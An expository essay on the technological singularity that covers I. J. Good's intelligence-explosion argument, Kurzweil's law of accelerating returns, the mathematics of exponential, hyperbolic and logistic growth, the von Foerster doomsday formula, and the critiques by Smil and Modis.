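# Exponential growth, technological acceleration and the intelligence explosion

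## What "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "exponential growth" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machines surpass human intelligence and technology then changes faster than people can follow. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds, and an intelligence explosion is a process in which machines might reach that level by designing better machines. Popular accounts often explain the subject with a graph of computing power that curves steeply upwards. Critics such as Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and the history of technology, reply that such curves level off. Writers have used the word "singularity" for several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false, so whether this objection succeeds depends on which claim it addresses.

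### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
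2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would be better designers again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
4. People would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Later quotations of the passage often drop this proviso.)

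None of these steps specifies a growth curve. Good had the idea by 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an "explosion" would follow once a good enough machine began designing a better one. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his 1962 essay, defines "explosive" in a note as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which is still a finite speed. In the same essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so his forecasts were wrong, but this doesn't refute his four steps, because none of them includes a date.

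Good's argument has gaps. The philosopher David Chalmers laid out its steps more formally in *The Singularity* (2010), with "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. The explosion depends on the last premise. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that no "defeater", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, intervenes. Good's version also doesn't establish how large the successive gains would be. If each machine designs a slightly better one, intelligence always rises, but gains that shrink quickly enough add up to very little. Gains of half a step, a quarter, an eighth and so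 on never total more than one step.

### Three schools of singularity talk

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for Good's idea and at least two others. In a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring roughly as much change as they have already lived through. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil speaks of a "law of accelerating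 returns", and according to a reference page on the forum LessWrong, he dates the singularity to 2045.

Yudkowsky's second school, the event horizon, goes back to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who introduced the word "singularity" in this sense. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The core claim is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes different in kind from anything that better gadgets could bring. The strong claim adds that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being that smart. For example, a person who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would play chess at Deep Blue's level. Vinge's own wording is a little softer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he called the event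 "a point where our models must be discarded", but he also guessed at what lies past it. He distinguished a "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" one that differs in quality, and doubted that a thousand years of speeded-up dog thought would add up to any human insight.

The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky added that the path need not be a smooth exponential.

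The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, under which the forecaster can't predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress would far outpace the old trend once faster and smarter minds were doing the research. The strong explosion and event horizon claims also conflict with each other. The first is that superintelligence will arrive rapidly, before physical limits stop progress, but under the second that period is unpredictable.

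Chalmers classified the meanings of "singularity" differently. In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the moderate sense, which he prefers, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, and whether they could depends on the shape of the growth curve.

### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage, so that its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity's size (or to some power of it), and the formula reaches infinity at a specific date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the table, all four quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after exactly one year. The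 entries show how many years from the start each takes to reach larger sizes.

| Size | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Hyperbolic (infinite at year 2) | Logistic (ceiling of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 1.875 | 5.8 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 1.938 | never |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 | never |

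At size 4 the logistic curve lags the exponential by about a tenth of a year, a gap that noise in real data would hide. In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

An exponential curve has no such date, because its value is finite at every time. It also has no "knee", or point where growth takes off, because its doubling time is constant. In the table's example, the curve from year 10 to year 20 is the curve from year 0 to year 10 multiplied by 1,024. The bend that appears on a graph depends on the vertical scale, and it moves to the right when the time axis is extended. The claim that "we are at the knee of the curve" therefore doesn't distinguish the present from any other time.

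A literal singularity therefore requires growth faster than any exponential. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a Princeton University blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that the name is a misnomer because the doubling time would have to keep shrinking towards zero, and he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that. He also noted that super-exponential growth is not always enough. The doubling times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. If successive doublings take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, the sum grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite.

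Felten went further and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially over time, which looks too strong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under Felten's post that human population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 percent. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to population figures, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Using data up to 2023, the physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, also finds a period of hyperbolic growth, beginning around 1700, with a fitted curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Population cannot be infinite, so the formulas must fail by those dates. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could reach 10 or 100 percent a year before hitting limits,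 which most people would count as a singularity anyway.

The "speed explosion" is a hyperbolic model of AI progress, which Chalmers traced to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The model assumes that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs running on those processors take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the total converges on four years. Chalmers pointed out that infinite speed is physically impossible, but he thought human thought was probably nowhere near the physical limits, which would leave room for a very large finite increase.

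An explosion in the everyday sense does not need super-exponential growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Neutron levels doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut the pile down after 28 minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that fission products release late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, but only in the first is the doubling time long enough for people to react and prevent a disaster.

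### Moore's law

The exponential most often cited in these debates is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Many writers quote 18 months, which fits computing performance better than transistor counts. According to Our World in Data, transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, while the computational capacity of computers doubled every year and a half between 1975 and 2009. The law describes an industry's record, and nothing in physics requires it to continue. Chip density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002, and its growth then slowed slightly, according to *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the blog Soft Machines.

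The same doubling time can correctly be stated as two different growth rates, which causes confusion. Felten equates an 18-month doubling time with growth of 60 percent a year, while Smil, in *Moore's Curse*, a column for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, equates it with 46 percent. Felten's figure is the total growth over a year. A quantity that doubles every 1.5 years is multiplied by 2^(1/1.5), or 1.587, in one year, a gain of 59 percent. Smil's figure is the continuous rate, ln 2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.462. A bank that paid 46 percent annual interest, compounded continuously, would increase a deposit by 59 percent in a year.

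The choice of doubling time matters far more. Doubling every 18 months for fifty years gives 33 doublings, roughly the ten-billion-fold increase that Felten mentions. Doubling every two years gives 25, about a 34-million-fold increase. Adding six months to the assumed doubling time makes the result more than 250 times smaller.

### Timing, mechanism and consequence

Vinge's 1993 paper used a trend like Moore's law to forecast when superintelligence would arrive. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and "based largely on this trend" Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. A change in the trend would change this forecast, but would not necessarily weaken the case for an intelligence explosion afterwards. Chalmers rejected hardware extrapolation as a guide because the bottleneck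 was software, and kept the rest of the argument by allowing centuries instead of decades for AI to arrive. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) also separates the claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 from the claim that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow it.

The speed explosion depends on processor speed continuing to double, because faster processors shorten each design cycle. If chips stop getting faster, the explosion stops too. Good's explosion depends instead on the ability of a better mind to design a better mind, and it could in principle happen on hardware of fixed speed. Chalmers therefore treats the two explosions as logically independent. Vinge also considered that hardware progress might depend on machine intelligence. He wrote that if machine intelligence proved out of reach, hardware performance would begin to level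 off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

Vinge argued that progress will be much more rapid when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, which makes faster growth a result of the machines' arrival. But a general speed-up could have other causes, and Yudkowsky treats it as a different thesis from the intelligence explosion. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Skilled labour becomes as easy to copy as software, and the world economy doubles in a matter of months, without any mind smarter than a human being. Decades of steady growth at today's rates would count against the claim that the great acceleration is already under way, but on Good's argument we would expect such growth until a machine can take over the work of designing its successor.

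## The case that technological change accelerates toward a singularity

Two separate bodies of evidence support the accelerating change school. Kurzweil draws the first mostly from the history of computing and uses it to predict when human-level AI and the singularity will arrive. Economists supplied the second by studying population and output over thousands of years, nearly all of them before computers existed. Both rest on a feedback loop in which people use existing inventions to invent more, so invention speeds up.

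### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, presented this feedback as a property of every evolutionary process, and he counts technology as one. His argument runs as follows:

1. Each stage of the process supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, whereas today's designers use computers that work out many of the details of their successors, as he put it in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004).
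2. Better tools make the next improvement come sooner, so the results (speed, say, or performance per dollar) grow exponentially.
3. People invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.
4. Any one method, or "paradigm", runs out eventually and follows an S-curve. A new method then takes over, and the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.

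Kurzweil's argument ends with a reply to critics such as Smil and the physicist Theodore Modis, who object that exponential curves level off. He agrees that each paradigm's curve levels off, and that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until the food runs out. But he thinks technology draws on its own accumulated tools and on human ingenuity in changing markets, which have no such near limit. Matter and energy do limit computation, though he expected nobody to come near that limit this century.

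Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, so he could predict its end by 2019 and still expect computing to keep getting cheaper.

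This is better evidence than a single extrapolated curve, because growth continued through several changes in the underlying physics. But four transitions are a small sample, and the chart doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready when silicon reaches its limits. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over in the 2010s. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but commercial computers in 2026 still run on silicon integrated circuits.

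Kurzweil backed the law with a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt is proportional to N × V. This produces "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. His equations do imply this result, but the solution he printed is wrong, because it simplifies to an exponential in t², which grows more slowly. The doubling time of the curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and about 8 months in 2045. The curve grows super-exponentially but never becomes infinite.

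The predicted growth depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W, which means each new piece of knowledge adds as much computing power as the last. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If each unit of knowledge instead raised performance by a fixed percentage, performance would follow a hyperbola and reach infinity in a finite time. If each unit added less than the one before, growth would be slower than exponential. We can't tell from the historical chart which assumption is right, because people and money supplied much of the research effort behind the growth it shows.

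Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. I think this broader claim is much weaker than the one about computing.

A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years would give about 14,800 years of progress. His figure matches a calculation that applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. More seriously, nobody knows how to measure a year of progress, and he chose the milestones himself.

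### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, and enough to match ten billion brains around 2049. He argues that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because if computing power doubles about every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by only about six years.

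Kurzweil calls this hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He proposed to get the software by copying the brain, which meant scanning it in fine detail, working out what each region computes, and running the same algorithms on faster machines. He expected robots the size of blood cells to do the scanning from inside the brain by about 2030. He later added that the task is manageable because the human genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. But a genome is a set of instructions that cells carry out in a growing body, and his count leaves out the complexity of the cells and the body.

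He thinks a machine that reached the human level would necessarily go on to surpass it. A person who learns French can't copy the skill into someone else's head, whereas one computer can pass what it has learned to billions of others. Electronic circuits are also millions of times faster than neurons, and computers don't forget.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave hardware and software a chapter each and dated the singularity to 2045. By then he had halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined, and that a trillion dollars of annual spending would buy a billion times that. He kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), along with 2029 for human-level AI. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly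 said that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", and that by 2045 people will multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

### The exchange with Kevin Kelly

Nothing special happens to Kurzweil's curve in 2045. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, so people at any date could believe that the singularity was just ahead.

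In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that exponential growth is mathematically smooth but argued that its effects can still be abrupt. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared, but three later doublings from 10 million nodes changed the world. He also said that "singularity" refers to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can't easily see, so discussions of infinity are "not relevant".

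Kelly had also cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who extended one of Kurzweil's own charts. The chart plots the gaps between major events in evolution and technology against how long ago they happened, with both axes on logarithmic scales, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. If the line continues, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present day, and a similar chart drawn in 1900 could have given the same result for 1900. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart shows only that change has accelerated. In his view, a forecaster may extend a straight line only when time is on a linear scale, and must also check that new paradigms are available to continue the trend.

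The reply answers the charge that he had mistaken an exponential for a hyperbola. It also makes his date depend on a judgement about how much computing it takes to transform society, and that amount can't be determined from the curve.

### How the dated forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were too early, though some were not far off. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed that mark in 2013. He missed by more when he forecast that $1,000 would buy the same speed by 2023. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision and roughly eight times as many at low precision. Per $1,000, that is between 50 and 400 times less than he predicted. Low precision is the fairer comparison, because he was assuming the simple calculations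 that neural networks use. In his reply to Kelly, though, he cited estimates of the brain's needs as low as 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which the card already exceeds at low precision.

Kurzweil did worse at predicting how people would use the technology. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he wrote that computers would "disappear" by 2009, and that glasses and contact lenses would project images onto the retina and immerse the wearer in virtual reality. The fast wireless internet he also forecast did spread, but the displays did not. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 86 percent of his 147 forecasts for 2009 as correct or nearly so. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, and the volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

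On software, he was partly right about the result but wrong about the route. He wrote in 2001 that computers would read and understand text by the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature, which is close to how developers came to train language models. But he considered reverse engineering the brain the most compelling route, and in 2006 he expected it to take about twenty years. Neuroscientists are still far from that goal, and developers built the AI systems of the 2020s without it. His forecast for 2029 is still open, and if it comes true, that will be weak evidence for his forecasting method.

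### Acceleration before computers

The economist Michael Kremer offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on computer chips. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the observation that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces ideas twice as fast. For most of history, better technology mainly fed more people instead of making them richer. More people therefore meant faster technological progress, which meant faster population growth, so the population's growth rate should have risen in proportion to its size.

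Kremer found roughly this pattern in population estimates that reach back to one million BCE, until growth slowed in recent decades. He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that cut several populations off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans re-established contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The comparison has few cases, and the regions' geography differed in other ways, but it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to ancient population figures.

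In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson divided economic history into modes of exponential growth, with the world economy doubling every couple of hundred thousand years under hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or less under industry. The acceleration comes from the jumps between modes. If another jump of similar size came, the economy would double in days or weeks. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson said that the pattern only weakly suggests a third.

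David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the smooth version, fitting a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The median projection reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the natural resources that production uses up. His date doesn't confirm Kurzweil's 2045, though the two are close, because Roodman's is the year in which a formula breaks down and Kurzweil's is the year in which computing passes a level that he chose.

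Ben Garfinkel questioned the data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Figures for population and output before the modern era are largely guesses, and the case for smooth acceleration depends heavily on the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Thousands of years of slow, uneven growth followed by a single large jump would fit the reliable part of the record about as well. If that is what happened, history is evidence that growth can accelerate enormously, but not that it tends to.

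### The doomsday formula, worked through

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had applied a similar feedback to world population in 1960. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to a logistic curve. The three reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits. They let the growth rate rise with population N:

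dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), which gives N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the date and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and got K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, and news.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* takes the choice of day as a sign that he was joking. Because k is almost 1, N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time.

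In mid-1960, 66.37 years remained. Raising 66.37 to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by that gives 2.81 billion. The table gives the results for other dates, at mid-year unless stated. The real figure for 1950 comes from Statistics Times' *World population*, the 2025 figure from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, and the rest from United Nations estimates.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula compared with reality |
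|---|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 2% too low |
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 11% too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 3.6 times too high |
| October 2025 | about 160 | 8.25 | 19 times too high |

The formula also fits 1700 well, giving 580 million people against modern estimates of roughly 600 million. For the year 1 it gives only 95 million, while modern estimates mostly fall between 170 and 300 million. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds slow exponential growth and then a gradual speed-up before his hyperbola begins around 1700. He attributes the shift to hyperbolic growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This supports Garfinkel's suspicion that the neat curve describes a few centuries rather than all of history.

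Within those centuries, the fit may reflect a real mechanism. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA (via news.at) that larger populations may have produced more knowledge, which improved survival and allowed further growth. Most of the speed-up came from falling mortality, especially among children. But child mortality can't fall below zero, and birth rates also fell, because people almost everywhere now want about two children.

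For thirty years after population growth stopped accelerating, the population total remained level with or ahead of the formula's forecast, so the forecast's failure was visible only in the growth rate. According to Statistics Times, real growth peaked at 2.28 percent in 1963 and is down to 0.83 percent in 2026. The formula's growth rate, 0.99 divided by the years remaining, was only 1.5 percent in 1960 and passed 2 percent in 1977. Real growth therefore stayed above the formula's rate until the mid-1970s, and the lead it had built up took years to disappear. The formula outperformed many demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts the crossover around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has population ahead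 in 1994.

The later values were biologically impossible in any case. At the start of 2025, the formula implies growth of 53 percent a year. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each would have had to bear more than two children that year, even if nobody died.

Population's path after the hyperbolic growth is less certain. Yakovenko predicts that population will peak around 2030, which would require growth to fall from 0.8 percent to zero within four years. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports a UN projection that seems more plausible, with a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

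### What the argument needs to reach superintelligence

In the loop Kremer described, more technology supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened once societies stopped having larger families as they grew richer. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) concluded that the slowdown in population growth had "cancelled" the singularity, but that AI might revive it by letting money buy machines that do research. The machines' ideas would raise output, which would pay for more machines. The SSC Podcast version (2019) opens with Alexander's warning that the argument is very speculative.

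The revived loop needs AI that can take over research from people, and no population curve can show that such AI is possible or when it will come. Kurzweil's curve has the same gap, because it measures the price of calculation. He needs a separate argument that somebody will find the right software. He argues that they will find it by reverse-engineering the brain, but AI has not developed that way.

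Machines that could do all human research, such as Hanson's emulated brains, would not have to be superintelligent. But the advantages Kurzweil lists (speed, memory and easy copying) would give them at least what Vinge called weak superhumanity. To argue that minds better in kind would follow, the accelerating change school has to borrow Good's premise that such machines could design more capable successors, and show that the gains would not shrink from one generation to the next.

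## The case against extrapolating exponential trends

Most critics of the accelerating change school accept that computing improved exponentially for decades, but object to extending the trend to other technologies or far into the future. Smil argues that computer chips are an exception among technologies and, with many others, that every phase of exponential growth must end. Theodore Modis goes further and claims that the shape of the curve shows roughly how much growth remains, which he thinks is too little for a singularity. Smil is largely right on both points. Modis's estimate has done badly since he published it, for a reason that limits what anyone can conclude from an S-curve.

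### Computer chips are not typical

In his column for IEEE Spectrum, Smil compared Moore's law with progress in food, energy, materials and transport. The table gives his average rates and the doubling time each implies. The battery figure is from his 2023 book *Invention and Innovation*, as quoted in the newsletter essay *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*.

| What improved | Period | Rate per year | Doubling time |
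|---|---|---|---|
| US corn yields | since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Light per watt from indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Energy density of batteries | 1900–2022 | 2% | 35 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Transistors on a chip | since the 1970s | 46% | 18 months |

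Over fifty years, improving by 2 percent a year multiplies performance by about 2.7, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by ten billion. Smil's 2023 book gives chips a slower rate of 35 percent a year, or a doubling about every two years. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of the book in American Affairs, pairs the 35 percent rate with the ten-billion-fold gain, which requires doubling every 18 months. At either rate, chips have improved far more than corn.

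Smil concludes that "exponential growth has not taken place" in farming, energy or transport. But steady growth of 2 percent a year is also exponential, and it produces large gains over time. The newsletter essay cites Our World in Data's finding that South Koreans are on average 32 times richer than in 1950, even though the economy as a whole has no Moore's law. An average rate doesn't show whether growth was steady, however. American farmers have added roughly two bushels of corn an acre every year since the 1950s, which is linear growth, so the annual percentage increase has been falling. Travel speed rose from 35 kilometres an hour on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 on the Boeing 707 in 1958, and today's Boeing 787 is only a few percent faster.

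Chips could improve so much because a smaller device can store the same number. Most other machines have to do a physical job of fixed size. A car must move a person, and no power station can turn more than 100 percent of its heat into electricity. The best gas-fired plants already exceed 60 percent, so their efficiency cannot double again.

Physics doesn't explain every plateau, though. From 1976 until airlines retired it in 2003, Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at more than twice the speed of a 707. The review in American Affairs contrasts Smil's physical explanation of slow progress with that of the investor Peter Thiel, who blames regulation, bureaucracy and other social causes. The reviewer sides with Thiel, arguing that political opposition and alarmed media coverage held back supersonic flight and nuclear power more than technical defects did. If that is right, some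 of the slow rates of progress Smil describes could rise under different policies.

His comparison is a good argument against expecting medicine or energy to improve as fast as chips have. It is weaker against the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil restricts to information technologies. It also doesn't show that AI will improve slowly, because AI runs on chips. Slow progress in energy and materials could still limit how much AI changes the physical economy.

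### Exponential phases end

Smil's *Growth* (2019) collects records of how bacteria, trees, machines, cities and economies have grown. *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020), a review for Physics World, notes that the height of a sunflower in summer, the average area of American houses and the spread of mobile phones have all followed a similar S-shaped path. Growth of this kind slows when something runs short, such as light for the sunflower or new customers for the phone company. Smil thinks the final constraint on whole economies is energy. According to Seymour's *Patterning Slowdown*, Smil regards growth since 1800 as the product of a probably short-lived burst of energy from fossil fuels, which people can burn only once.

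The faster something grows, the sooner it reaches a given limit. If a technology could still improve a million-fold before it met a physical limit, it would get there in about 700 years at 2 percent growth a year, or in about 30 years if it doubled every 18 months.

Smil's general point is therefore close to certain, but it is hard to use without a date for when growth will slow. A review of *Growth* in The New Atlantis complains that warnings of this type are "never wrong, only early". Smil is more specific about chips. Curtis reports that Smil expects Moore's law to slow because transistor features have shrunk to the atomic scale, but also expects specialised chips and other improvements to keep computing power growing rapidly. This is a large concession, since AI developers need computing power, whether it comes from denser transistors or better design.

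Another reviewer, Desrochers (2020), questions whether plants and animals are a good guide to human technology. In *The Paradoxical Malthusian*, he argues that people combine existing things in new ways when a resource runs short, which plants cannot do, and that Smil's own histories of technology are full of examples. He makes a good case that limits can move, but showing that they always move in time to keep a trend on its old course would take a much stronger argument.

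### Smil on Kurzweil and AI

Smil thinks the success of microchips has distorted people's expectations of everything else. *Innovation with grains of salt* (2024) calls recent media excitement about AI "supernaïve hype" and describes Kurzweil's claims as more extreme still, singling out his forecast that, sometime between 2029 and 2035, ageing will stop raising the yearly risk of death for people who look after their health. Smil thinks invention has not generally accelerated over the past 150 years, with computing the most important exception. People still make electricity with steam turbines, produce steel in blast furnaces and fly between continents on gas turbines, so he calls the world of 2024 "just a version of the world of 1974".

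Smil has mostly attacked particular forecasts about AI itself. In an excerpt from *Invention and Innovation*, Smil (2023) recalls predictions that AI would take over medical diagnosis and that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. He notes that in January 2022 IBM announced it was selling Watson, its AI system for health care. He concludes in the same book, as quoted by Entrepreneurial Leaders, that progress in AI "must be measured across decades and generations".

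These forecasts did fail, but they are weak evidence about the AI of the 2020s. IBM built Watson before large language models existed, and Smil's book came out less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. His statement that there were no fully self-driving cars in 2022 was too strong, because Waymo had been carrying paying passengers without a driver in part of the Phoenix area since 2020.

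The 2024 article does discuss language models, and Smil holds them to a demanding standard. He doubts that AI will do much to eliminate nuclear weapons, develop Africa's economy or end malnutrition, and he may well be right. But those problems persist for political and economic reasons as well as for lack of ideas, so AI could become far more capable than people without solving them. Smil doesn't argue in the article that machine intelligence has a limit near the human level.

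### Modis's factor of ten

Modis tries to supply the missing limit. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic curve, on which growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the quantity reaches half the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Well before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)). If p is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. The excess is 1 percent when p is 0.01, 15 percent when p is 0.13 and 100 percent at the halfway point.

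Modis argues that most people would see a difference of 15 percent as a clear break. At that point the quantity has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so it can still grow about seven-fold. He proposes this point as the latest place for Kurzweil's "knee", the moment when an exponential starts to have very serious effects on society. He agrees, though, that exponential curves have no real knee.

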